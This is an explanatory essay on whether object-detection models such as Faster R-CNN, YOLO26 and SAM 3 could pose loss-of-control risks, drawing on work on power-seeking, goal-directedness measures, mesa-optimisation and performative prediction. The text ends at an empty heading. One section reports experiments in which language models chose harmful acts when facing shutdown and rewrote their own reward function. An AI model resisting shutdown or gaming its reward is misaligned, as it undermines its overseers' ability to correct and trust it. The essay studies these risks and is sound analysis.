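# Safety concerns for AI models that detect and classify but do not act

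## What detection models compute and how they differ from agents

A perception model is a trained program that turns sensor data, such as a photograph or a video frame, into a description of what it shows. The description may be a label for the whole image, the positions of objects in it, or the identity of a person. A detector is a perception model that identifies and locates objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score. Cars, robots, surveillance cameras and augmented-reality headsets run detectors, often on small chips that must process each frame in milliseconds.

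The best-known argument that AI could threaten humanity's survival concerns systems that pursue goals against human wishes. A detector makes no plans and has no obvious goals, so the argument does not clearly apply to it. A detector can still lead to harm if engineers connect it to a machine that moves, if it misses a pedestrian, or if a government uses it to track people through a city. How serious these risks are depends partly on what the detector computes, which is simpler than its results suggest.

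### From pixels to boxes

A photograph of a street with pedestrians, parked cars and a bus, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, is stored in memory as a grid of 1.8 million numbers, three colour values for each pixel. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector and gives figures for an image of this size. The detector's steps are still a good guide to the process, although later designs have merged or dropped some of them.

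In the first step, the model passes small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter is a set of learned weights that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or patch of colour in the early layers or part of an object in the later ones. The output is a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. The learned features are the few hundred numbers at each position.

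The network then scores nine reference boxes at every position, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidates for the one photograph. It gives each candidate a score for whether it contains any object, plus four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. Most candidates cover only road or sky. Many of the good ones are near copies of each other, because several neighbouring positions produce boxes for the same pedestrian.

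To remove the copies, the program measures how much the boxes overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a candidate box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6.

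Non-maximum suppression, the standard way of removing duplicates, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. In crowds, it can delete the box around a real person, because two people walking close together can produce boxes that overlap past the limit. With a limit of 0.7, about 2,000 candidates remain. The best 300 or so go to a second stage, which computes a score for each class, such as person, car or bus, and adjusts the edges of the box again.

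Finally, the program reports the boxes that score above a confidence threshold and discards the rest. Whoever deploys the detector, rather than the network itself, sets this threshold.

Newer designs produce the same kind of output faster. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks (networks of sliding filters like those above) still use non-maximum suppression. Their detector avoids this step by training two output branches on the same features. One branch may match many boxes to each object, which supplies plenty of training signal, while the other must produce a single box per object. Normally only the second branch runs after training. Their five model sizes take between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 198 for the more accurate version of Faster R-CNN on the hardware of its day.

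### Training, and the choice of threshold

A detector learns from images on which people have drawn and labelled the correct boxes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For the first stage of Faster R-CNN the loss is, with the symbols slightly simplified:

`L = (1/N_cls) Σ E_cls(p, y) + λ (1/N_box) Σ y · E_box(t, u)`

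The sums run over candidate boxes. The first term is classification error, where p is the predicted probability that a candidate contains an object, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The second term is box error, the gap between the predicted position and size, t, and the labelled ones, u. This term is multiplied by y, so patches of background add nothing to it. The constant λ balances the two terms, and Ren and colleagues found that accuracy changed by only about one point as they varied λ from 1 to 100. The second stage has a loss of the same form, with object classes in place of the yes-or-no label.

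IoU also determines which candidates count as containing an object. A candidate is positive if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7 (or if no other candidate fits that object better) and negative if its IoU is below 0.3 for every labelled box. The rest do not count towards the loss. Jocher and colleagues point out that under the matching rule common in recent YOLO detectors, a very small object may match no candidate, so the network gets no training signal from it. A distant pedestrian can be this small. They changed the rule to guarantee small objects a match.

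Two ratios describe how well the finished detector does. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the labelled box passes some bar, often 0.5. Say the street holds ten pedestrians, and the detector gives these results for the class "person" (the numbers are invented):

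| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | False alarms | Pedestrians missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 finds three more pedestrians and adds two false alarms, perhaps a shop mannequin and a folded parasol. Lowering it again to 0.1 adds three more false alarms but finds no more pedestrians, because the tenth is standing behind a van and no candidate box covers him. The best threshold depends on the use. A rescue team searching a hillside from the air would probably accept the false alarms at 0.3, but a car that brakes hard for false alarms endangers the traffic behind it.

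Most benchmarks avoid choosing a confidence threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises precision over all levels of recall and averages the result over classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it gives little information about how a model behaves at a particular threshold. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also criticises average precision for ignoring calibration, meaning whether boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. The paper's own benchmark counts only predictions above 0.5, to imitate real use.

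SAM 3, from Meta, is another detection model that works without a fixed list of classes. A user types a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", and the model outlines every match in an image or a short video. To score each candidate, it multiplies the estimated probability that the thing is present anywhere in the picture by the estimated probability that the candidate is a match if the thing is present. On the part of the benchmark that three people annotated independently, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system tested and an estimated 72.8 for humans.

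General vision models produce only the features that a detector works from. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on images without human labels. The model outputs no boxes, but with its weights frozen it served as the base for a detector that reached 66.1 mAP on COCO. The same frozen features work for other tasks, such as labelling every pixel by category or estimating depth, so the model isn't tied to a particular use.

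### What a detector lacks at run time

Engineers normally freeze the weights when training ends. A plain image detector then computes a fixed function, so the same photograph gives the same boxes. It has no memory between images, so if a cyclist is visible in one frame and hidden behind a bus in the next, the second output doesn't include her.

The network also does not choose among actions. It always outputs a list of boxes, classes and scores, and no step of the computation compares what would happen in the street if the list were different. The network receives no signal about the effects of its output, such as whether the car brakes or an operator ignores the alert, and its training loss had no term for these effects.

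Trackers are the main exception. SAM 3 joins its detector to a tracker that follows each object through a video, using a memory bank of features from earlier frames. The tracker's past predictions therefore affect its later ones, and a mistake can carry forward. To limit this, Carion and colleagues periodically replace the tracker's predictions with fresh, high-confidence detections. The memory stores what objects looked like and where they were, but not what anyone did with the output. This separation is less clear for a tracker on a moving car, because the next frame depends partly on how the car steered.

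Developers also use a model's results to train later versions. The SAM 3 team had people and other AI models check the model's masks (the outlines it draws around objects), collected the failures, and retrained it more than a dozen times. This feedback came during development and concerned whether the masks were accurate and complete.

### Models, acting systems and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or classification, and that may form the core of a larger system. A detector is a model in this sense.

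An acting system is a larger system in which a model's outputs trigger decisions or physical actions. Automatic emergency braking is a simple example. It combines a detector, an estimate of distance, and a rule that applies the brakes when an object labelled "person" comes too close. The same detector could sort holiday photographs, but the braking system gives it different affordances, which are the actions and channels through which a system can affect the world. On its own, a detector has only one channel, the list of detections it returns to the program that called it.

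An agent chooses actions to bring about some states of the world rather than others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals", and contrast agents with a proposed kind of AI that would only explain what it observes. A detector does even less, since it reports a bus without explaining why the bus is there.

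The line between an acting system and an agent is not sharp. A fixed braking rule arguably serves a goal, but the goal belongs to the engineers who wrote the rule, and the system never weighs one plan against another. It helps to treat goal-directedness as a matter of how far an aim the system pursues explains its outputs. Researchers have proposed formal tests for it.

In one experiment, Carion and colleagues connected SAM 3 to a language model that handles requests too complex for a noun phrase. The language model proposes a phrase, inspects the masks that SAM 3 returns, and tries another phrase until the result is good enough. The researchers reasonably call the combined system an agent, because it keeps going until it meets a target. But the language model runs the loop and determines when to stop, while SAM 3 processes each query as it would one from any other source.

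### Loss of control, misuse and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A failure could kill thousands of people without being an existential risk.

The usual explanation of how AI could lead to such an outcome is loss of control, which comes in two forms. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues say this requires a system that is capable of undermining control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed with the access and opportunity to do so. Some experts they cite think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible, while others think the whole loss-of-control scenario is implausible.

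Passive loss of control can happen without such behaviour, when people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the systems' decisions or cannot follow them. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which gives the fuller account, traces this worry partly to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated recommendations without enough scrutiny. Competition makes the problem worse because a company or an army may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival. The same edition warns that the field has no standard terminology for these scenarios.

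The 2026 definition of a loss of control scenario refers to "general-purpose AI systems", while a detector is narrow AI, built for one task or a few similar ones. But the definition of the passive form of loss of control requires only that people adopt AI systems broadly and rely on them too much, and a detector could meet that condition just by detecting.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a model that works as designed. This excludes attacks that trick a detector into failing and honest mistakes by its operator. Dual use means that the same model or method serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Detection is almost inherently dual-use, because a program that finds people in aerial images can guide a rescue helicopter or an armed drone with the same bounding boxes.

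The safety of detectors then depends on three questions that must be answered separately: whether the model could pursue anything itself, what happens when it makes mistakes, and what people can do with its correct outputs.

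## Whether the argument about AI escaping control applies to a model without goals

In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people who try to stop it. The argument that this could happen depends on several claims about what the system can do and how it selects its actions. Most of these claims do not hold for a detector, but some of the obvious reasons for thinking so are wrong, and deciding whether a classifier can have a preference is harder than it sounds.

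### The premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in six steps that run to 2070. Engineers become able to build powerful AI systems that plan, and they have strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do but still look worth deploying. Some deployed systems seek power and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

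Several of these steps are forecasts about engineers and companies. The part of the argument that concerns the system itself comes to five premises:

1. The system has advanced capabilities. It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. It plans towards goals. It has objectives, and it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve them and then carries the plans out.
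3. It is aware of its situation. Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow if it gained power or lost it.
4. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system like this has a reason to seek power whatever its objectives are.
5. People fail to correct the system before the damage becomes permanent.

The premise about power is known as instrumental convergence. A system that runs a chain of bakeries can bake more bread with more money, and it can bake none after someone switches it off. The same would hold if it ran hospitals. According to Carlsmith, this separates the argument from ordinary worries about technology. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does passive damage. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, and it cannot outwit the people containing it.

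### A detector checked against them

The premise about capability fails for a detector on its own. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power does not include finding pedestrians in photographs, though the list is open because the skills that bring power can change as technology and society change. A government that can locate anyone in a city certainly holds a kind of power, but the detector it uses does not. Carlsmith's condition also requires a system that can more or less fully automate the task, and a detector automates only the looking. Someone else has to decide whom to look for and what to do next. The premise fails less clearly than some of the others, because Carlsmith allows a capable system to consist of many smaller ones, and a detector could be one of these.

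The planning premise fails more clearly, but the fact that a detector only returns bounding boxes isn't enough to show this. Carlsmith's definition of an agent requires no particular range of actions, and a system that can only answer questions may meet it. The fact that a detector computes a fixed function isn't enough either, because all complex thought consists of many simple steps, so behaviour that comes from simple rules may still amount to planning.

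Whether the argument applies depends on how the system arrives at its output. A planner has a model of which outputs lead to which outcomes, and it selects an output because the outcome rates highly by its objectives. Carlsmith also includes systems close enough to this for the same predictions to hold. A detector does not compare outcomes in this way when it scores a bounding box.

Carlsmith's examples support this reading. He thinks that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero plan, but that thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. He also counts various self-driving cars as planners, at least as he understands them. A car may therefore plan even if the detector inside it does not.

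Carlsmith explains awareness by asking what would happen if a system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A system that meets the condition can answer such questions about as well as a person can, and it uses the same knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not meet it because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars do not meet it either, though he says he has not investigated this. A detector such as SAM 3 falls further short. It could probably outline an off switch in a photograph if a user typed "off switch", but it would process the switch in the same way as any other object.

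Instrumental convergence may well be true, but it is a claim about systems that have objectives, so it gives no reason to expect a model without objectives to try to escape control.

The argument also requires that people fail to correct the system. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it will not resist losing that power. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it reached an existential scale. He suggests that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking agents than contamination is, since they spread by copying themselves. A detector does not copy itself, and if an operator finds that it misses cyclists and switches it off, it will stay off. People might still leave a bad detector running because they trust it too much,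 or because its faulty sensing hides from them that they have lost control, but the detector would not be causing that failure to protect itself.

The power-seeking argument needs all five premises, so it would fail for a detector simply because a detector does not plan. The argument therefore gives no reason to fear detectors. They may still be unsafe, and Carlsmith says there are other reasons to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe.

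He also writes that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins do not seem to require planning or awareness at current levels of performance, but he leaves open which methods would emerge if developers optimised much harder. Present detectors do not meet the argument's planning premise because of how they work, but some future designs might.

### Where the evidence of dangerous behaviour comes from

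Researchers have found some signs of the properties that the argument requires, but in agentic general-purpose AI, which is a different kind of system from a model that only detects and classifies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

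They judged six properties "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training). They called autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies of it gave opposite results, and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study got the top rating for how well its results would hold in real use.

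The experiments depended on language. In one, researchers tested 16 models in scenarios where the model faced shutdown and could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful. Some models chose the harmful act, although Uuk and colleagues caution that these models may have been solving the problem as the scenario framed it. In another, researchers trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In less than 1 per cent of later trials, the models rewrote their own reward function, which no one had trained them to do.

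Uuk and colleagues state that the evaluations in this field use large language models and systems built on them, partly because researchers can draw out their behaviour with prompts. Researchers could not run most of these tests on a detector, because it has no input through which they could tell it, for example, that it will be replaced.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that deception in a system that works without text might take the form of withholding data. A detector that leaves out a pedestrian withholds data in a loose sense, but their definition of strategic deception requires that the system induce a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The omission is therefore just an error unless something in the detector selects it for what it will achieve.

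The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so newer language models may deserve different grades. It considers only power-seeking systems and leaves out passive loss of control, the form that does not require a system to have goals. It is therefore reasonable evidence that the worry about language-model agents deserves attention, but almost no evidence for or against the same worry about detectors.

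### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on superintelligent agents, divide agency differently, into the three pillars of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Intelligence here includes both knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

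All three are weak in a detector, but affordances are easy to add. An engineer can connect the output to a barrier or a brake in an afternoon, without changing the model's weights. Intelligence is harder to add, because the detector was trained on labelled images and contains little information about anything else.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to model human text is not goal-directed, but a user can make it behave as if it were by writing a goal into the prompt. The model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. A plain detector takes in only pixels, and SAM 3 takes in pixels and a noun phrase, so a user can't write a goal into the input of either. The goal would have to come from training or from another program that uses the detector.

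Bengio and colleagues restrict two pillars of agency in their design for a safe system, rather than relying on the absence of one, because agency comes in degrees and a pillar that seems absent may be present to some extent. They also warn that narrow AI systems could collude, though a detector would need some goal to do so.

They add that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system with a preference has to store that preference. A plain detector keeps no record of an image after processing it, but its weights persist. Training could in principle leave a preference in those weights, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of a classifier in which it does.

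### Whether class weights give a detector a preference

On their account, a classifier trained with log likelihood is not goal-directed, but one trained with twice as much weight on one class has a preference. Log likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to the labels that people assigned, and it is highest when the model matches the true frequencies, so nobody has to choose which answer to favour. Doubling the weight of a class is an arbitrary choice that makes the trained model favour that class.

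This matters because developers of detectors often weight classes. Pedestrians and cyclists are rare compared with background, and missing one is worse than a false alarm. Suppose that a patch of an image has probability q of showing a pedestrian, as far as anyone could tell from the pixels. With plain log likelihood, the best score for the patch is q. If the developer doubles the weight on pedestrians, the score that minimises the loss becomes:

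`p = 2q / (2q + (1 − q)) = 2q / (1 + q)`

A patch with a one-in-three chance of showing a pedestrian now gets a score of one half. A weighted detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 will therefore report the same patches as an unweighted detector with a threshold of about 0.33, at least if both have learned perfectly. The supposed preference has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which whoever deploys the detector can change at any time.

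Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The class weight does not quite fit that definition because it is a preference over labels. For a given street scene, it penalizes one kind of mistake more than another, but it does not rank a street full of pedestrians above an empty one.

A preference over labels can still affect the world. If the detector controls a car's brakes, doubling the weight on pedestrians will make the car brake more often. But the detector does not pursue braking. If the brakes wore out and the car began to stop too late, the detector would not report more pedestrians to compensate. A developer can remove the preference by changing one number and retraining the model, and the model will do nothing to prevent this.

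Class weighting seems to matter little to the argument about AI escaping control. It does show that having a preference is a weaker condition than having a goal that could bring a model into conflict with people. Few detectors would be entirely free of preferences. Even the constant that balances classification error against box error in Faster R-CNN reflects somebody's view of which mistakes matter more. Such a preference would be more worrying if developers chose the class weights automatically, based on what happened in the street, because the effects of the model's labels would then influence which model they kept.

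### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Researchers have tried to replace arguments of this kind with formal tests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing outputs) if its actions affected the world differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method, which begins with a causal diagram. Some variables stand for events, such as where a mouse runs. Others, called mechanisms, stand for the rules that connect events, such as whether running left leads to cheese. If changing that mechanism changes the mouse's policy, the mouse counts as an agent.

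To apply the test to a detector, suppose that one watches the entrance to a car park, and a barrier opens whenever the detector reports "car". An electrician then rewires the barrier so that it closes on "car" and opens on "no car". A human attendant who wanted to let cars in would soon start giving the opposite signal. The detector, with its weights frozen, gives the same reports and keeps the cars out, so by this test it is not an agent.

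The result can depend on whether "the system" includes the training process. If it does, changing the labels on the training images would change the detector. Rewiring the barrier still would not, as long as nobody uses the barrier's behaviour to choose between models. Training is consequence-invariant when real-world effects never feed back into it in this way, and for a detector trained like this, the result is the same whether or not training counts as part of the system.

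MacDermott and colleagues criticise the test, and two of them, MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on the paper that proposed it. They point out that the same situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent in one diagram but not in the other. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer to what they see as a question of degree.

### Measuring goal-directedness on a scale

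MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that "it is trying to bring about this outcome" helps to predict its behaviour. For a single decision with n possible outputs, the definition is, with the symbols slightly simplified:

`MEG = max over π* of E[ log π*(output | input) − log(1/n) ]`

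Here π* is a hypothetical policy that aims at the outcome with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The expectation E is taken over the real system's behavior. The formula finds the level of competence that best predicts the system, then measures how much better this prediction is than one that assumes the system picks its outputs at random.

In one example, a mouse can run left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0 if it runs at random, 0.19 if it runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and log 2, or 0.69, if it always does. That is the maximum score for a choice between two options. The scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

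The calculation for the car park is similar if half of all images show cars and the detector correctly labels 90 per cent of the images with cars and 90 per cent of those without. The first outcome to measure is "the label is correct". The hypothetical policy that best predicts the detector picks the right label 90 per cent of the time. It gives the detector's actual outputs an average log probability of 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.33, while random choice gives −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.37, which equals log 2 minus the entropy of a 90/10 split.

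The same detector scores 0 when measured against the goal "the barrier opens". A policy aimed only at opening the barrier would report "car" at a constant rate, whatever the image showed. The detector reports "car" for half of all images, so the constant rate that best predicts its reports is one half, which is no better than chance.

If the car park becomes busier, so that 80 per cent of images show cars, the detector reports "car" for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of them. A policy that outputs "car" 74 per cent of the time, whatever the image shows, is now slightly useful for predicting the detector's output. The score for "the barrier opens" rises to log 2 minus the entropy of 0.74, about 0.12, although the detector's weights have not changed.

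| Outcome | 50% cars | 80% cars | 20% cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The barrier opens | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A car is at the entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, few cars arrive and the barrier stays mostly shut, yet the score for opening it is again 0.12. MEG has no sign, so a system that reliably avoids an outcome scores as high as one that reliably brings it about. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system avoids the outcome. The bottom row is 0 because the detector's report cannot affect whether a car has arrived, and they prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

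The example also suggests that class weighting adds little to the score. Suppose a higher weight on cars makes the detector right about 98 per cent of cars but only 75 per cent of empty entrances. If half the images show cars and half show empty entrances, it reports "car" 61.5 per cent of the time. Its score for "the barrier opens" is then about 0.03, which is lower than the score produced by a busy afternoon.

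### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of explanation better fits what a system does. A device follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and nearly always takes the action that serves it best. Orseau and colleagues combine many possible rules into one prediction and many possible goals into another, begin with even odds, and apply Bayes' theorem:

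`P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)`

M_agent is the probability that the goal-based explanations, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and M_device is the same for the rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were more than 900 to 1. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, since even a clumsy route to a distant place is hard to explain otherwise. It counted as a device when it ran in circles or followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the wall-following path better than the assumption that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

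Orseau and colleagues did not test a detector, and it is not obvious how one would score. They call the thermostat, an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. They also discuss the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. This part only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

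A detector is also a huge list of weights, but describing it as an agent with a goal might not be any shorter. "It wants to label images correctly" is short, but it leaves out which labels are correct. The rules of Go fit on a page and let an observer work out which positions count as a win, whereas nobody has a short rule for which arrangements of pixels count as a car. A precise statement of the detector's goal would have to describe what cars look like, which might take about as much space as the detector itself. An observer who already knew what cars look like could leave that description out, and Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on what the observer knows.

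So the agent-or-device test could go either way. Even if it classified the detector as an agent whose goal is to give correct labels, the detector would still not make plans or represent the possibility of being switched off. For example, it is very natural to describe AlphaGo's reactive network as having goals, but nobody needs to guard against it seeking power.

### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

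The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is a common objection to these tests. The car park scores seem to support it, because the same detector gets 0.37, 0.12 or 0 depending on which outcome someone chooses to measure and how many cars arrive.

In a worse example, the owners of the car park switch the detector off as soon as it makes a mistake. The detector then stays on exactly when its label is correct, so it scores 0.37 for staying on. A naive reader would take this score as evidence of self-preservation, although the program only sorts pictures of a driveway.

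MacDermott and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that a system's MEG score depends heavily on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough set of possible goals, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score for producing its own outputs, so they see little point in measuring a language model against the text it writes. Scoring a detector on correct labels comes close to this, because labels are its only actions. But a score will be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They conclude that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables gives about a system's goals. A low score therefore does not show that a system has no goals.

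Orseau and colleagues concede even more. Their subtitle calls their definition of agency "relative", and they describe the result as a subjective probability.

The defenders can reply that only some of these attributions survive a change of circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals should still predict a system's behaviour when someone intervenes, while spurious ones predict it only in the conditions where they happened to fit. They leave this to future work, but the car park example is simple enough to try it on. If the owners start switching the detector off whenever it reports "car", a system that was trying to stay on would stop reporting cars. The detector carries on as before, and with balanced images its score for staying on drops from 0.37 to 0, while its score for correct labels does not change.

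The choice of what to measure is therefore less arbitrary than the objection suggests. Two observers who begin with different lists of outcomes can still agree on an experiment, and they will see the same result. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through certain nearer ones, its score for the distant outcome cannot be higher than its score for the nearer ones taken together. This limits how far the observers need to look. The car park's income depends on the detector only through the barrier and the cars that arrive. The detector scores 0.37 for those two together, so its score for income cannot be higher than that.

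The reply is less convincing for systems that nobody can rewire and rerun at will. Measuring MEG requires trying different policies in the system's environment, and a large model might behave differently in a situation no one has tried. MacDermott and colleagues think that reading goals from a network's internal workings could eventually do better, but they say that research is in its infancy.

None of this is really necessary for a plain detector with frozen weights, because an engineer can see from the program that the network cannot adjust its reports in response to their effects. This reasoning no longer covers the whole system once the developers use what happened at the barrier to train or select the next version.

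## How goals or feedback could arise in training

Training could create safety problems in two ways, although a detector with frozen weights does not adjust its reports in response to their effects. The training algorithm might produce a network that pursues a goal, even though nobody wrote one into the loss function. The model's reports might also change the world that supplies its next training data, which can happen without a goal.

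### Networks that learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss, but the network it produces usually isn't one. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. The paper puts image classifiers in the same category as bottle caps.

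The network that scores best in training may sometimes be one that itself searches for outputs that meet some objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is whatever worked during training, so it can differ from the loss. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other object is red, it would then navigate skilfully to that object instead of a door.

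The object detector Faster R-CNN scores about 20,000 candidate boxes and keeps the best, so it nearly fits the literal definition of an optimiser. But engineers wrote that search, so it did not arise in training, and the score only estimates whether a box contains an object. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives that extend to the real world.

Their main reason to expect learned search is that some environments are too varied for ready-made rules. They express this in a toy model, in which training settles on the amount of searching, x, that gives the best result:

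`x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]`

P is the total optimisation that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, and f(x) is the number of bits training uses to build a network that can do x bits of searching when it runs. Training has to spread the bits it puts into ready-made rules over all N situations, while a search at run time applies in full to the current one. An extra bit of searching is therefore worth building if training uses fewer than N bits to build it. This favours search in chess, which has a huge number of positions.

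Street photographs are varied too, but they don't each need a different policy. The same filters for wheels and legs work on almost any street, so N is much smaller than the number of photographs. The other conditions that Hubinger and colleagues discuss also look fairly weak for a plain detector with fixed labels:

| Condition that favours learned search | Plain detector |
|---|---|
| Plenty of computation at run time | Often a few milliseconds per image |
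| Memory that carries over between steps | None, though trackers have some |
| A large model that can represent many algorithms | Varies, up to billions of parameters in DINOv3 |
| Pressure towards short, general programs | Some, because filters share weights across the image |
| A need to model people, who themselves plan | Little for finding a pedestrian, more for predicting her path |

Larger vision models with memory meet more of these conditions, so the comparison leaves open that some of them learn to search. But a network might search only for the interpretation of a blurred shape that best fits the pixels, which would give it no reason to influence the street. Trying to influence the street would not improve its score either, because people drew the labels before the network produced any output.

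Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They offered theoretical arguments rather than examples. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so accuracy tests alone cannot determine whether a vision model is one.

### Predictions that change their own data

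A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts, and so changes the data that later models learn from. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with the formal treatment. Their central quantity is the performative risk:

`PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of [ ℓ(z; θ) ]`

Here θ is the model's weights, z is an example, such as an image with its correct label, and ℓ is the loss. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of examples, D. This formula uses D(θ) instead because the examples depend on which model is deployed.

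*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as a causal intervention and studies cases where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank's forecast that a borrower will default may affect whether they do if it leads the bank to charge more interest. A detector's report can affect which photographs come next, though it can't change what is in the photograph it describes.

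If the detector at the car park entrance always reports "no car", the barrier stays shut and drivers eventually stop coming. Every image then shows an empty driveway, so the detector is always right and its performative risk is zero, even though the car park is useless. The detector is performatively optimal, because no model could have a lower risk. It is also performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on the new images would not change it.

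*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that even a predictor that is calibrated on the outcomes it shapes can have the highest possible performative risk. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* recommends continuous involvement by institutions rather than a search for a stable point. The empty car park is a reason to agree that stability is not enough.

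### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

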